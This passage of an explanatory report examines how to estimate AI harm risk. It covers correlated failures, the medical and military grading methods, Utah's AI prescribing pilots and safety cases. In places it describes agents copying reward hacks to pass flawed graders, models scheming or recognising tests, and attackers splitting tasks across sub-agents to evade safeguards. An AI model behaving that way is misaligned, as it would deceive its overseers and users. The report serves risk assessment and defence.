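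## When multiplying the two estimates misleads

Multiplying two accurate estimates can give the wrong risk. The product of P1 and P2 is exact only if P2 describes the same misbehavior in the same settings as P1. The two estimates often come from different sources. A developer may measure how often its model misbehaves across all tasks, while its customers test how well their systems withstand a bad command. If the model misbehaves more often where misbehavior is more dangerous, multiplying those two averages underestimates the risk.

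### The missing covariance term

Suppose P1 and P2 vary from one setting to another, and E[ ] stands for the average over all tasks. The covariance of P1 and P2 measures whether they tend to be high in the same settings. Two lines show how it enters the risk of harm through misbehavior:

Cov(P1, P2) = E[(P1 − E[P1]) × (P2 − E[P2])] = E[P1 × P2] − E[P1] × E[P2]

P(harm) = E[P1 × P2] = E[P1] × E[P2] + Cov(P1, P2)

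Multiplying the two averages leaves out the last term. That term is zero if either probability is the same in every setting, and negative if one probability tends to be high where the other is low.

The database agent shows how large the term can be. Suppose a company uses one model both to answer employees' questions and to work in the live database. In chat, a wrong command destroys data only if an employee runs it. The figures in this example are invented.

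| Setting | Share of tasks | P1 | P2 | Share × P1 × P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 99% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| Live access | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

Adding the last column gives the true risk, about 1 loss per 100,000 tasks. The plain averages are 0.00109 for P1 and 0.0011 for P2, and their product is about 1.2 in a million, roughly one-eighth of the true risk. Using that product would lower the risk rating from "occasional" to "remote" on the five-level medical grid.

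Multiplying can also overestimate the risk. If the company multiplied the overall P1 by the P2 measured in live-access drills, the result would be about 11 times too high. And if the model misbehaved less often with live data than in other tasks, in only 1 task in 10,000, the product of the plain averages would be more than five times the true risk.

Estimating the risk in each setting and then adding the results, as the table does, fixes the problem. A single P2 weighted by each setting's share of the misbehavior, like the one for a developer's different customers, gives the same answer. That P2 is 0.93% here because live access accounts for 9% of the misbehavior but only 1% of the tasks.

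Calculating risk separately for each setting also changes which improvements look worthwhile. If the developer halved misbehavior in chat, the overall P1 would fall by 45% but the risk of loss by only 0.5%. Comparisons between products can go wrong for the same reason. A rival agent whose P1 and P2 were both 0.002 in every setting would have a true risk of 4 in a million. Multiplying the plain averages makes it look more than three times as risky as the first agent, but it is less than half as risky. Cox (2008) criticized a similar formula for terrorism risk because it does not adjust for correlations among its factors.

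Severity can also vary with the setting. Gasiola and colleagues define expected risk as the sum of each event's probability times its own severity. Multiplying an average probability by an average severity would again leave out a covariance term.

Dividing tasks into settings requires enough data on the dangerous settings. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would include only about 1,000 with live access, and about 10 cases of misbehavior among them. The developer would learn more by testing 10,000 live-access tasks and weighting the results by those tasks' true share of 1%. The developer can stop subdividing once either P1 or P2 is roughly constant within each group.

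### Copies that fail together

If an agent misbehaves in 1 task in 1,000, then 10,000 copies doing one task each will misbehave 10 times on average. That average is correct even though the copies don't fail independently. They share the same training, so an update or an unusual input that confuses one copy may confuse them all.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes a simple way to model this. With probability ρ, all the agents in a group succeed or fail together, and otherwise they act independently. The correlation between any two agents is then also ρ, and the number of independent agents that would provide as much information about the failure rate is:

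n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a ρ of only 0.01, 10,000 agents provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. They would also all misbehave at once in 1 of every 100,000 rounds of tasks, which independent agents would practically never do.

Such mass failures change P2 in the two-stage calculation. Suppose a hosting company fails to reverse 1 deletion in 1,000 when a few arrive at a time, but half of them when 10,000 arrive together. Scattered deletions then destroy an average of 0.01 databases per round, and mass failures destroy 0.05. An assessor who measured P2 only on scattered deletions would miss five sixths of the expected losses.

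The same problem arises when a second model checks the first one's work. The reviewer's chance of missing a mistake is part of P2, and it may be high for exactly the mistakes the first model makes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a formula for the same effect in programs by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, then:

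P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance plays the same role here as the covariance did for the database agent. In their small worked example, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. When the first program fails, the second fails 64% of the time.

AI systems show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but with independent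 failures the average would have been less than one.

Failures seem to overlap more when both agents use the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a main experiment of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent builds on the first one's work, but giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap significantly. Once the models differed, choosing one from another company made no further difference.

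Suppose the database agent and its reviewer each fail on 1 task in 10. If their failures are independent, mistakes will get through on 1 task in 100, but if their failures overlap by 90%, mistakes will get through on more than 9 in 100. A company should therefore test its reviewer on the agent's real mistakes, because the reviewer's general error rate could greatly understate P2.

### Misbehavior that spreads

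Agents that can see one another's work may also copy misbehavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

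| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| In a large network, no neighbor that cheated | 2% |
| In a large network, at least one neighbor that cheated | 44% |

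The statement about accepted code seems to explain the 33%. Of the single agents that read it and had nothing else to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't see the statement. The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this gave only partial protection, since about a third of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated.

Each large network had 256 agents, and every agent could see the code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

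These results cast serious doubt on a P1 measured on agents working alone, because the rate was 13 times higher once agents had seen an accepted cheat. They also suggest that the two stages are linked. A cheat is recorded as accepted when the automatic check misses it, and a weak check also makes bad work more likely to reach customers, so P1 and P2 would rise together.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all of them involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's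 notes.

Cheating can also start without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

### When someone chooses where to cause harm

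A person who wants to cause harm looks for dangerous settings, and a model with harmful aims might too. An agent that merely makes mistakes does not look for them, though it may make more mistakes there. Suppose a malicious agent misbehaves as often overall as the database agent, in 0.109% of tasks, but only when it has live access. It would cause about 11 times as much loss. If it also waited for databases with no working backup, P2 would approach 1 and the loss would be more than 100 times as great. Tests might not reveal this pattern, especially if the model recognized them as tests.

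Experts on terrorism have argued about this problem for years. The US Department of Homeland Security multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence, which roughly correspond to P1, P2 and severity. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that this product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Feedback, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others, was a harder problem than correlation between the factors. Analysts could in principle account for correlation by multiplying conditional probabilities.

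*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose the chance varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. An attacker who waits for at least 50% succeeds 75% of the time, and one who waits for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time. The defenses are the same in both cases, so nobody can work out P2 from the defenses alone.

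Attackers can also respond to a safeguard by changing their plans. Suppose an intruder who controls the database agent can either delete the company's data, with a 50% chance of lasting loss, or steal it, with a 40% chance of success. Better backups cut the chance of lasting loss from a deletion to 5%. The risk from mistaken deletions falls tenfold, but the intruder switches to theft, so the chance of serious harm from an attack falls only from 50% to 40%.

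Lowering P1 can have a similar effect. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions a hacking group that divided a campaign among several sub-agents to get past safeguards. A model that refuses more of the obviously harmful requests may therefore have a lower measured P1 while attackers get the same help in smaller pieces.

Brown and Cox suggest choosing defenses that limit the worst expected loss across all the attack probabilities that seem plausible. In one of their examples, a successful attack would kill a million people. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, so a defender who expects plan B would put everything into stopping it, saving 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will switch to plan A. Dividing the defenses between the two plans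 would then save 576,000 lives on average.

Jackson and colleagues raise the related concern that most current AI risk models describe one attack against fixed defenses. Simulating attackers and defenders who adapt is possible but adds more parameters that nobody can estimate well. As a simpler alternative, they suggest updating the models often.

### Which AI risks the product suits

Multiplying the two estimates suits accidental misbehavior, such as unrequested deletions and false reports about tool results, by agents that work separately in settings the assessor can list and test. The National Research Council similarly judged the department's flood and earthquake models to be near the state of the art, although errors of a factor of 3 to 10 are common in mature risk assessments. Even for floods, the probability of an event can affect the harm it causes, because better flood protection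 encourages people to build on the floodplain. A company whose agent rarely makes mistakes might likewise stop testing its backups, so it should remeasure P2 periodically.

For many copies of one model, multiplying the two estimates still works if the assessor treats a mass failure as a separate hazardous situation with its own P1 and P2. Evidence for that P1 is hard to find because a developer may release only a few major updates a year. Agents that share their work need to be tested in groups, with the same records and checks they will have when deployed.

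Multiplying the two estimates is a poor way to assess the risk from fraud, cyberattacks, sabotage and models that pursue harmful aims. The result can summarize last year's attacks, but it cannot predict what a new safeguard will achieve, because attackers will respond to the safeguard. Most deployed AI systems are exposed to both mistakes and attacks. An assessor can multiply the estimates for mistakes, but should not present the result as the total risk.

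## Using the medical alternatives for general-purpose AI

When an assessor can't estimate P1, or when multiplying it by P2 would mislead, they can instead apply the methods that medical device makers use without a probability. All of these methods have AI versions, and most work better for a product built on a general-purpose model than for the model itself.

### Assuming that the model will misbehave

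Suppose the company with the database agent requires an employee to approve every deletion and keeps separate backups. The employee fails to stop 1 unrequested deletion in 100, and the backups fail to restore the data after 1 in 100 of the deletions that get through, so P2 is 0.0001. The agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year. If it misbehaved on every task, the company would expect one lasting loss a year. If tests show that P1 is 0.01, the expected rate falls to one loss a century.

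Whether the company needs those tests depends on what a loss costs. Suppose the agent saves it $200,000 a year.

| Cost of one loss | Expected yearly cost if P1 is 1 | Expected yearly cost if P1 is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| $5 million | $5 million | $50,000 |

If a loss costs $2,000, the agent is worth using even if it always misbehaves, so the company can decide from the bound alone. If a loss costs $5 million, the bound is too loose to justify using the agent. The company would break even at a P1 of 4%, so it has to show that P1 is lower, but it doesn't need a precise estimate. If the agent misbehaves in 3 of 300 realistic test tasks, the company can be 95% confident that P1 is below about 2.6%.

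For the model's developer, the bound is almost useless. If customers with the same P2 give the agent 100 million tasks a day, the bound is 10,000 losses a day. If the agent misbehaves in 1 task in a million, the actual rate is one loss every 100 days.

The company also needs evidence for the P2 of 0.0001. To support it with 95% confidence, the company would have to run about 30,000 practice deletions through the whole chain without a loss. It could instead test the approvals and the backups separately, with about 300 trials each and no failures, but only if the backups are no more likely to fail on the deletions that employees wrongly approve. For example, they might be more likely to fail if a request to clear out "old backup copies" looked harmless to the employee but destroyed the means of recovery.

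Military analysts also typically set the probability of a software failure to 1 in fault trees, according to slides from NDIA, an American defense industry association. Some AI safety work likewise assumes that the model will misbehave, and looks for safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to get around them. This is a stricter assumption than the medical one, because a broken ventilator program might deliver too much or too little pressure, but it does not choose the failure that a nurse is least likely to notice.

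### Severity classes and capability thresholds

Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer classifies software by the worst injury a failure could cause. For a popular general-purpose model, that injury is nearly always death, because some users ask it about chest pain and others use it to write code for medical equipment. Every such model would be in class C, so the classification couldn't be used to tell which models are safer.

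AI developers use capability thresholds instead. In their safety frameworks, they list dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and commit to stronger safeguards for models that have them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as examples, and compares them to the safety integrity levels that engineers use for cars and industrial equipment.

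An engineer derives an integrity level from a risk assessment, and the level sets how much a safety function must reduce the risk. A capability threshold, by contrast, specifies when a developer should add safeguards but usually not how often those safeguards may fail. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards for the hazards behind each threshold, although they note that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels too.

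Capability thresholds separate models better than severity classes do, because developers test whether a model has the capability. But once all the leading models have crossed a threshold, it no longer separates them. A model that complies with half of all dangerous requests can be above the same threshold as one that complies with one in a million.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, partly deals with this problem. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. For each main risk, they must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so the model can't already be in the top tier. Signatories also agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the code accepts qualitative estimates, so a company can comply without putting a number on P1 or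 P2.

### Grading by severity and autonomy

The US Department of Defense grades software by how much control it has and how severe the harm from it could be. Khlaaf recommends the department's 2012 system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, as a basis for AI risk frameworks. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to military purchasing, says programs must assess hazards from AI and autonomy under the standard. The standard combines severity with probability for whole systems, but replaces probability with autonomy for software. It does so because the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, as quoted in LDRA's *MIL-STD-882E*, a page by a maker of software testing tools.

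The result is a criticality level from 1 (most critical) to 5. The table combines the standard's matrix, as reproduced in NDIA slides, with the ways a company might set up the database agent.

| Control category | Database agent | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Deletes data at once | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | Deletes data after a delay that leaves time to stop it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
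| Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone else to complete the deletion, with independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | Only advises the person who decides | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | Has no connection to the data | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic, and a loss of $1 million to $10 million is critical. If the company could lose $5 million, an agent that deletes data immediately is at level 1. With the same underlying model, the agent is at level 2 if the deletion is delayed, level 3 if a second party has independent safeguards, and level 4 if the agent only gives advice. A general-purpose model usually belongs in the catastrophic column, but even there, the products built on it are at different levels depending on their autonomy.

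The level determines how thoroughly the developer has to check the software. For level 1, this includes analyzing the requirements, architecture, design and code, and running in-depth safety tests. A company can do all of this for the ordinary program that passes the agent's commands to the database, but not for the model, because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads code. According to slides from NDIA, if a developer has not completed the required checks, the hazard gets a default risk level, which is High for level 1 software. That is a sensible default for AI too, since it counts missing evidence against the product.

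Two products at the same level may still have gone through very different checks. According to LDRA, the military's companion handbook offers example tasks rather than fixed objectives, and each program agrees on its own list of tasks with the customer.

The larger weakness is that an agent's official level of autonomy may not match its autonomy in practice. An employee who approves 200 deletions a day will probably stop reading the requests, and the agent will then be close to autonomous whatever its official category. The model's developer cannot assign a category, because each customer decides how much control to give the model.

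### Safeguards built on a similar model

Outside controls as simple as a pressure valve are the easiest medical alternative to apply to AI. A database that blocks an agent's deletion, or delays it for 48 hours, works the same way however the model behaves. Written instructions to the model are much weaker. MIL-STD-882E advises programs not to rely only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for hazards that could be catastrophic or critical. An instruction not to delete data is much like a sign, and a model can fail to follow it.

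Many AI safeguards are themselves models that read another model's inputs, outputs or reasoning. Such a safeguard counts as an outside control only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the model it guards. In the experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two agents running the same small model usually failed together, so a second copy of a model should count for little as a safeguard. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) suggests using several different kinds of filters to stop a language model from leaking data. As with the agent's reviewer, a company should test each extra filter on the cases that the others missed.

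Safeguards can also fail together when they rely on the same information. An employee who approves a deletion after reading the agent's summary depends on the agent to describe the deletion correctly. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in had a similar weakness. A person or program that checks the command and its target directly gives more independent protection, even if the program uses a less capable model.

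### Whether careful training means fewer failures

Under ISO/TR 24971, development should be more careful when the possible harm is worse or the outside controls are weaker. A general-purpose model can cause severe harm, and its developer does not know what controls its customers have, so this rule always leads to the most careful process. It does not indicate which steps in that process matter.

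There is some good evidence about individual steps. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it acts. This training cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from more than 10% to less than 1%. The evidence is more direct than most of the evidence for careful software development because it compares models before and after a specific change.

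But the comparison comes from tests, and a model that recognizes tests may improve less in real use. The comparison also shows that the process worked only by measuring the rate of misbehavior (P1), whereas process rigor is supposed to help when P1 is unknown. There seems to be no comparable evidence that developers with stricter procedures overall release models that fail less often.

Adding a step can also create a new problem. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer can't remove everything relevant to weapons from its training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Some risk remains, so the developer adds deliberative alignment. But training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear), and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. More training steps are therefore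 weak evidence of a safer model unless the developer also measures their side effects.

### Exploitability and misuse

A developer could score ways around a model's refusals by how easily an attacker could use them, as the FDA does for weaknesses in medical devices. The developer could record how many attempts a trick takes, how much skill it requires, and whether it works on other dangerous requests. It would then know to block a trick that anyone can copy from a forum before one that took an expert 40 hours.

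The score would not help when the attacker doesn't need a trick. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, and exploitability belongs to security. The fraudster who asks for a letter about new bank details, for example, exploits no weakness. For such requests, developers need to consider what the model can do for a criminal, which is closer to a capability test.

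Exploitability can also change quickly. Once someone publishes a method that took an expert a week to find, other people can use it in minutes. If a developer releases a model's weights, users with the necessary skills can retrain the model to stop refusing, so its refusals provide little protection against them.

Some strategies against attackers need neither a probability of attack nor an exploitability score. Gutfraind and Bier list several from military science and game theory, including deception and randomization. Suppose a company can have people inspect only 20% of the sessions in which its agent uses live data. If it always inspects the same departments, an intruder can use another one. If it chooses sessions at random, every malicious session has a 20% chance of being inspected, and an intruder who needs ten sessions has an 89% chance of having at least one inspected. The company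 can do this without estimating how likely an intrusion is, but its inspectors still have to recognize one when they see it.

### A limited release in Utah

Another way to manage an unknown probability is to start with a small, low-risk use and watch it closely. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers adults in Utah and will run for a year. The system can only choose from treatments approved in advance.

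The limits mostly reduce the severity of harm. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system can prescribe only low-risk drugs that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A wrong prescription is therefore likely to cause irritation or wasted time rather than lasting injury.

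Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages. The two accounts differ on the details, perhaps because the state's page describes the general rules for this type of pilot.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | For 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
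| 3 | Physicians review a sample every week | Physicians review at least 10% every month |

Under the state's rules, a pilot can move to the second stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI never misses a case it should have turned away. A severe injury or critical system failure stops the automatic prescriptions and restores full physician review. The company must report such events within 24 hours.

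These rules still rely on probabilities. The agreement rate is a rough estimate of P1, because a physician who disagrees may be wrong. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% range for the true rate of disagreement is about 1.6% to 11.3%. A perfect record on missed exclusions is weak evidence if few patients should have been turned away. With only 10 such patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Independent auditors also test these limits, which can make up for the small number of real cases.

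The pilot will reveal even less about rare injuries. If the system's mistakes seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no such injury among 600 patients. The state relies on the short drug list to keep serious injuries rare, because the reviews alone could not show that they are rare.

Utah's other prescribing pilots, which cover refills rather than new prescriptions, show how to make such tests more informative. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes the rules for Legion Health, which needs more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and then more than 99% over the next 1,000. Nine disagreements, the most allowed in the second group, would put the true disagreement rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence.

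An agreement rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months of the pilot, which is run by the company Doctronic. That is a good result if two physicians would also disagree with each other 9% of the time, but a poor one if they would disagree only 1% of the time. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish both rates.

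Utah has also changed when Doctronic's pilot qualifies for lighter supervision. At first, the whole pilot could qualify after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250, so a good record on common, safe drugs no longer helps a riskier group qualify. This is a practical answer to the averaging problem that arises when P1 and P2 vary between settings.

The state's medical board has raised concerns about how the pilots are supervised. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review, since a state can waive only its own rules.

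A developer can also release a general-purpose model in stages, but without the features that make Utah's approach convincing. The model's tasks aren't limited to anything like a short drug list, so the first few hundred users may never try the ones that turn out to be dangerous. People also can't take over if something goes wrong. Checking 10% of 100 million daily tasks would mean reading 10 million a day. The approach does suit a company that uses a general-purpose model for one narrow job. For example, the company could let the database agent correct addresses before allowing it to delete anything.

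### Safety cases

An assessor who uses several of these methods can combine the results in a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and aviation, railways and the armed forces later did the same. Since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute has studied safety cases for advanced AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

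Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that most AI safety cases use the name without following the traditional method. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep working on it until they retire the system. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made just before release, that tests found nothing dangerous. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not simply because test planes didn't crash.

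The criticism is fair, but the comparison with aircraft is limited. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker part will survive a bird strike, while an AI developer often cannot explain why a change in training made a model safer. Arguments that a model is safe therefore have to rely more on tests than they do in aviation. Records of careful decisions would still help, for example by showing that a developer investigated a worrying result instead of retraining the model until the result disappeared.

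According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. He thinks that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers only part of the objection, because a company that has to argue for its own product has a motive to look for favorable evidence. Safety engineers have the same worry about their own industries, and use the term "paper safety" for a case that is written merely to justify a decision already made.

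Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety case. Its main claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe, and it supports this claim by examining two dangers, weapons-related capabilities and deceptive behavior. For each, it lists controls during development, at release and afterwards. The sketch illustrates the format clearly, but examining two dangers cannot support such a broad claim, and the sketch doesn't indicate how likely either danger would be with those controls in place.

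A safety case can and should include probabilities, as a narrow example shows. Suppose the company with the database agent claims that it will lose data less than once in ten years. With 10,000 tasks a year and a P2 of 0.0001, the claim holds if P1 is below 0.1, which the company can easily test. The company also has to show that the test tasks resemble real ones, that the practice deletions resemble what the agent would do, and that the agent does not misbehave most where the backups are weakest. Multiplying P1 by P2 leaves these assumptions unstated, but a safety case spells them out so that critics can challenge them.

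### What companies lose without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier make the broadest case for managing risk without probabilities. A full probabilistic assessment needs a list of everything that could go wrong, with estimates of how often each failure would happen and how much harm it would do. They argue that systems built on language models are too new and open-ended for such a list, especially when attackers adapt. Instead, they offer more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, finance and other fields, including robust design, early detection, checklists, defenses against adversaries and long-term planning.

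Many of the strategies are sensible, but there is little evidence that they help. In an earlier study, reviewers considered the whole collection for a system that answered questions from a knowledge base and sometimes made things up. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that the team had already considered or used another 31%. These figures don't measure how many errors the strategies prevented. Gutfraind and Bier also ask a language model to match strategies to projects, and report that most of its raw suggestions are infeasible or too complex.

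They narrow the list by considering the consequences of failure, the available resources and whether attackers are a concern. That still leaves a few dozen strategies, and a company has to decide which to pay for first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists ranking such efforts as one purpose of risk management.

Ranking risks by severity alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose two faults could each cost the company $5 million, and it can afford to fix only one. The first has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a loss each year, and a new safeguard would cut that to 1 in 1,000. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a different safeguard would eliminate it. The first safeguard saves an average of $45,000 a year and the second saves $500. Someone who looked only at severity might choose the second because it removes a hazard completely.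 Rough estimates are enough to prevent this mistake, since the first safeguard would still come out ahead if one of them were off by a factor of ten.

Even the military standard that treats software probabilities as unreliable uses probability for systems as a whole. Catastrophic accidents all have the same severity, but the standard's matrix rates their risk differently depending on how probable they are. The risk is High if the accident is likely to happen at some point in an item's life, Serious if it is unlikely but possible, and Medium if its probability is below about one in a million.

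The largest risks make this problem worse. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite, so no benefit could justify releasing the model and every safeguard would be worth its cost, however high. They point to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But judging whether a cost is disproportionate requires at least a rough estimate of how much the safeguard lowers the probability of harm.

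Nolla Health hopes to treat people who would otherwise wait a long time for a doctor or go without care. Whether that benefit justifies the risk depends on how many people the system helps and how often its mistakes hurt someone, and a severity rating doesn't measure either.

Gutfraind and Bier concede much of this. They recommend their strategies mainly for new applications with little data, and expect probabilities to guide cheaper and better choices as data accumulate. They wrote in 2025 that such data were rarely available for AI. OpenAI has since published rates for several kinds of accidental misbehavior, so the case for avoiding probabilities is now weaker for those kinds. It is still strong for attacks that nobody has tried, because an invented probability could lead a company to rank a serious danger below a minor problem that has been measured well. A company can avoid this by ranking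 accidents by expected loss and attacks by severity and exploitability, in separate lists, and deciding openly how much to spend on each.
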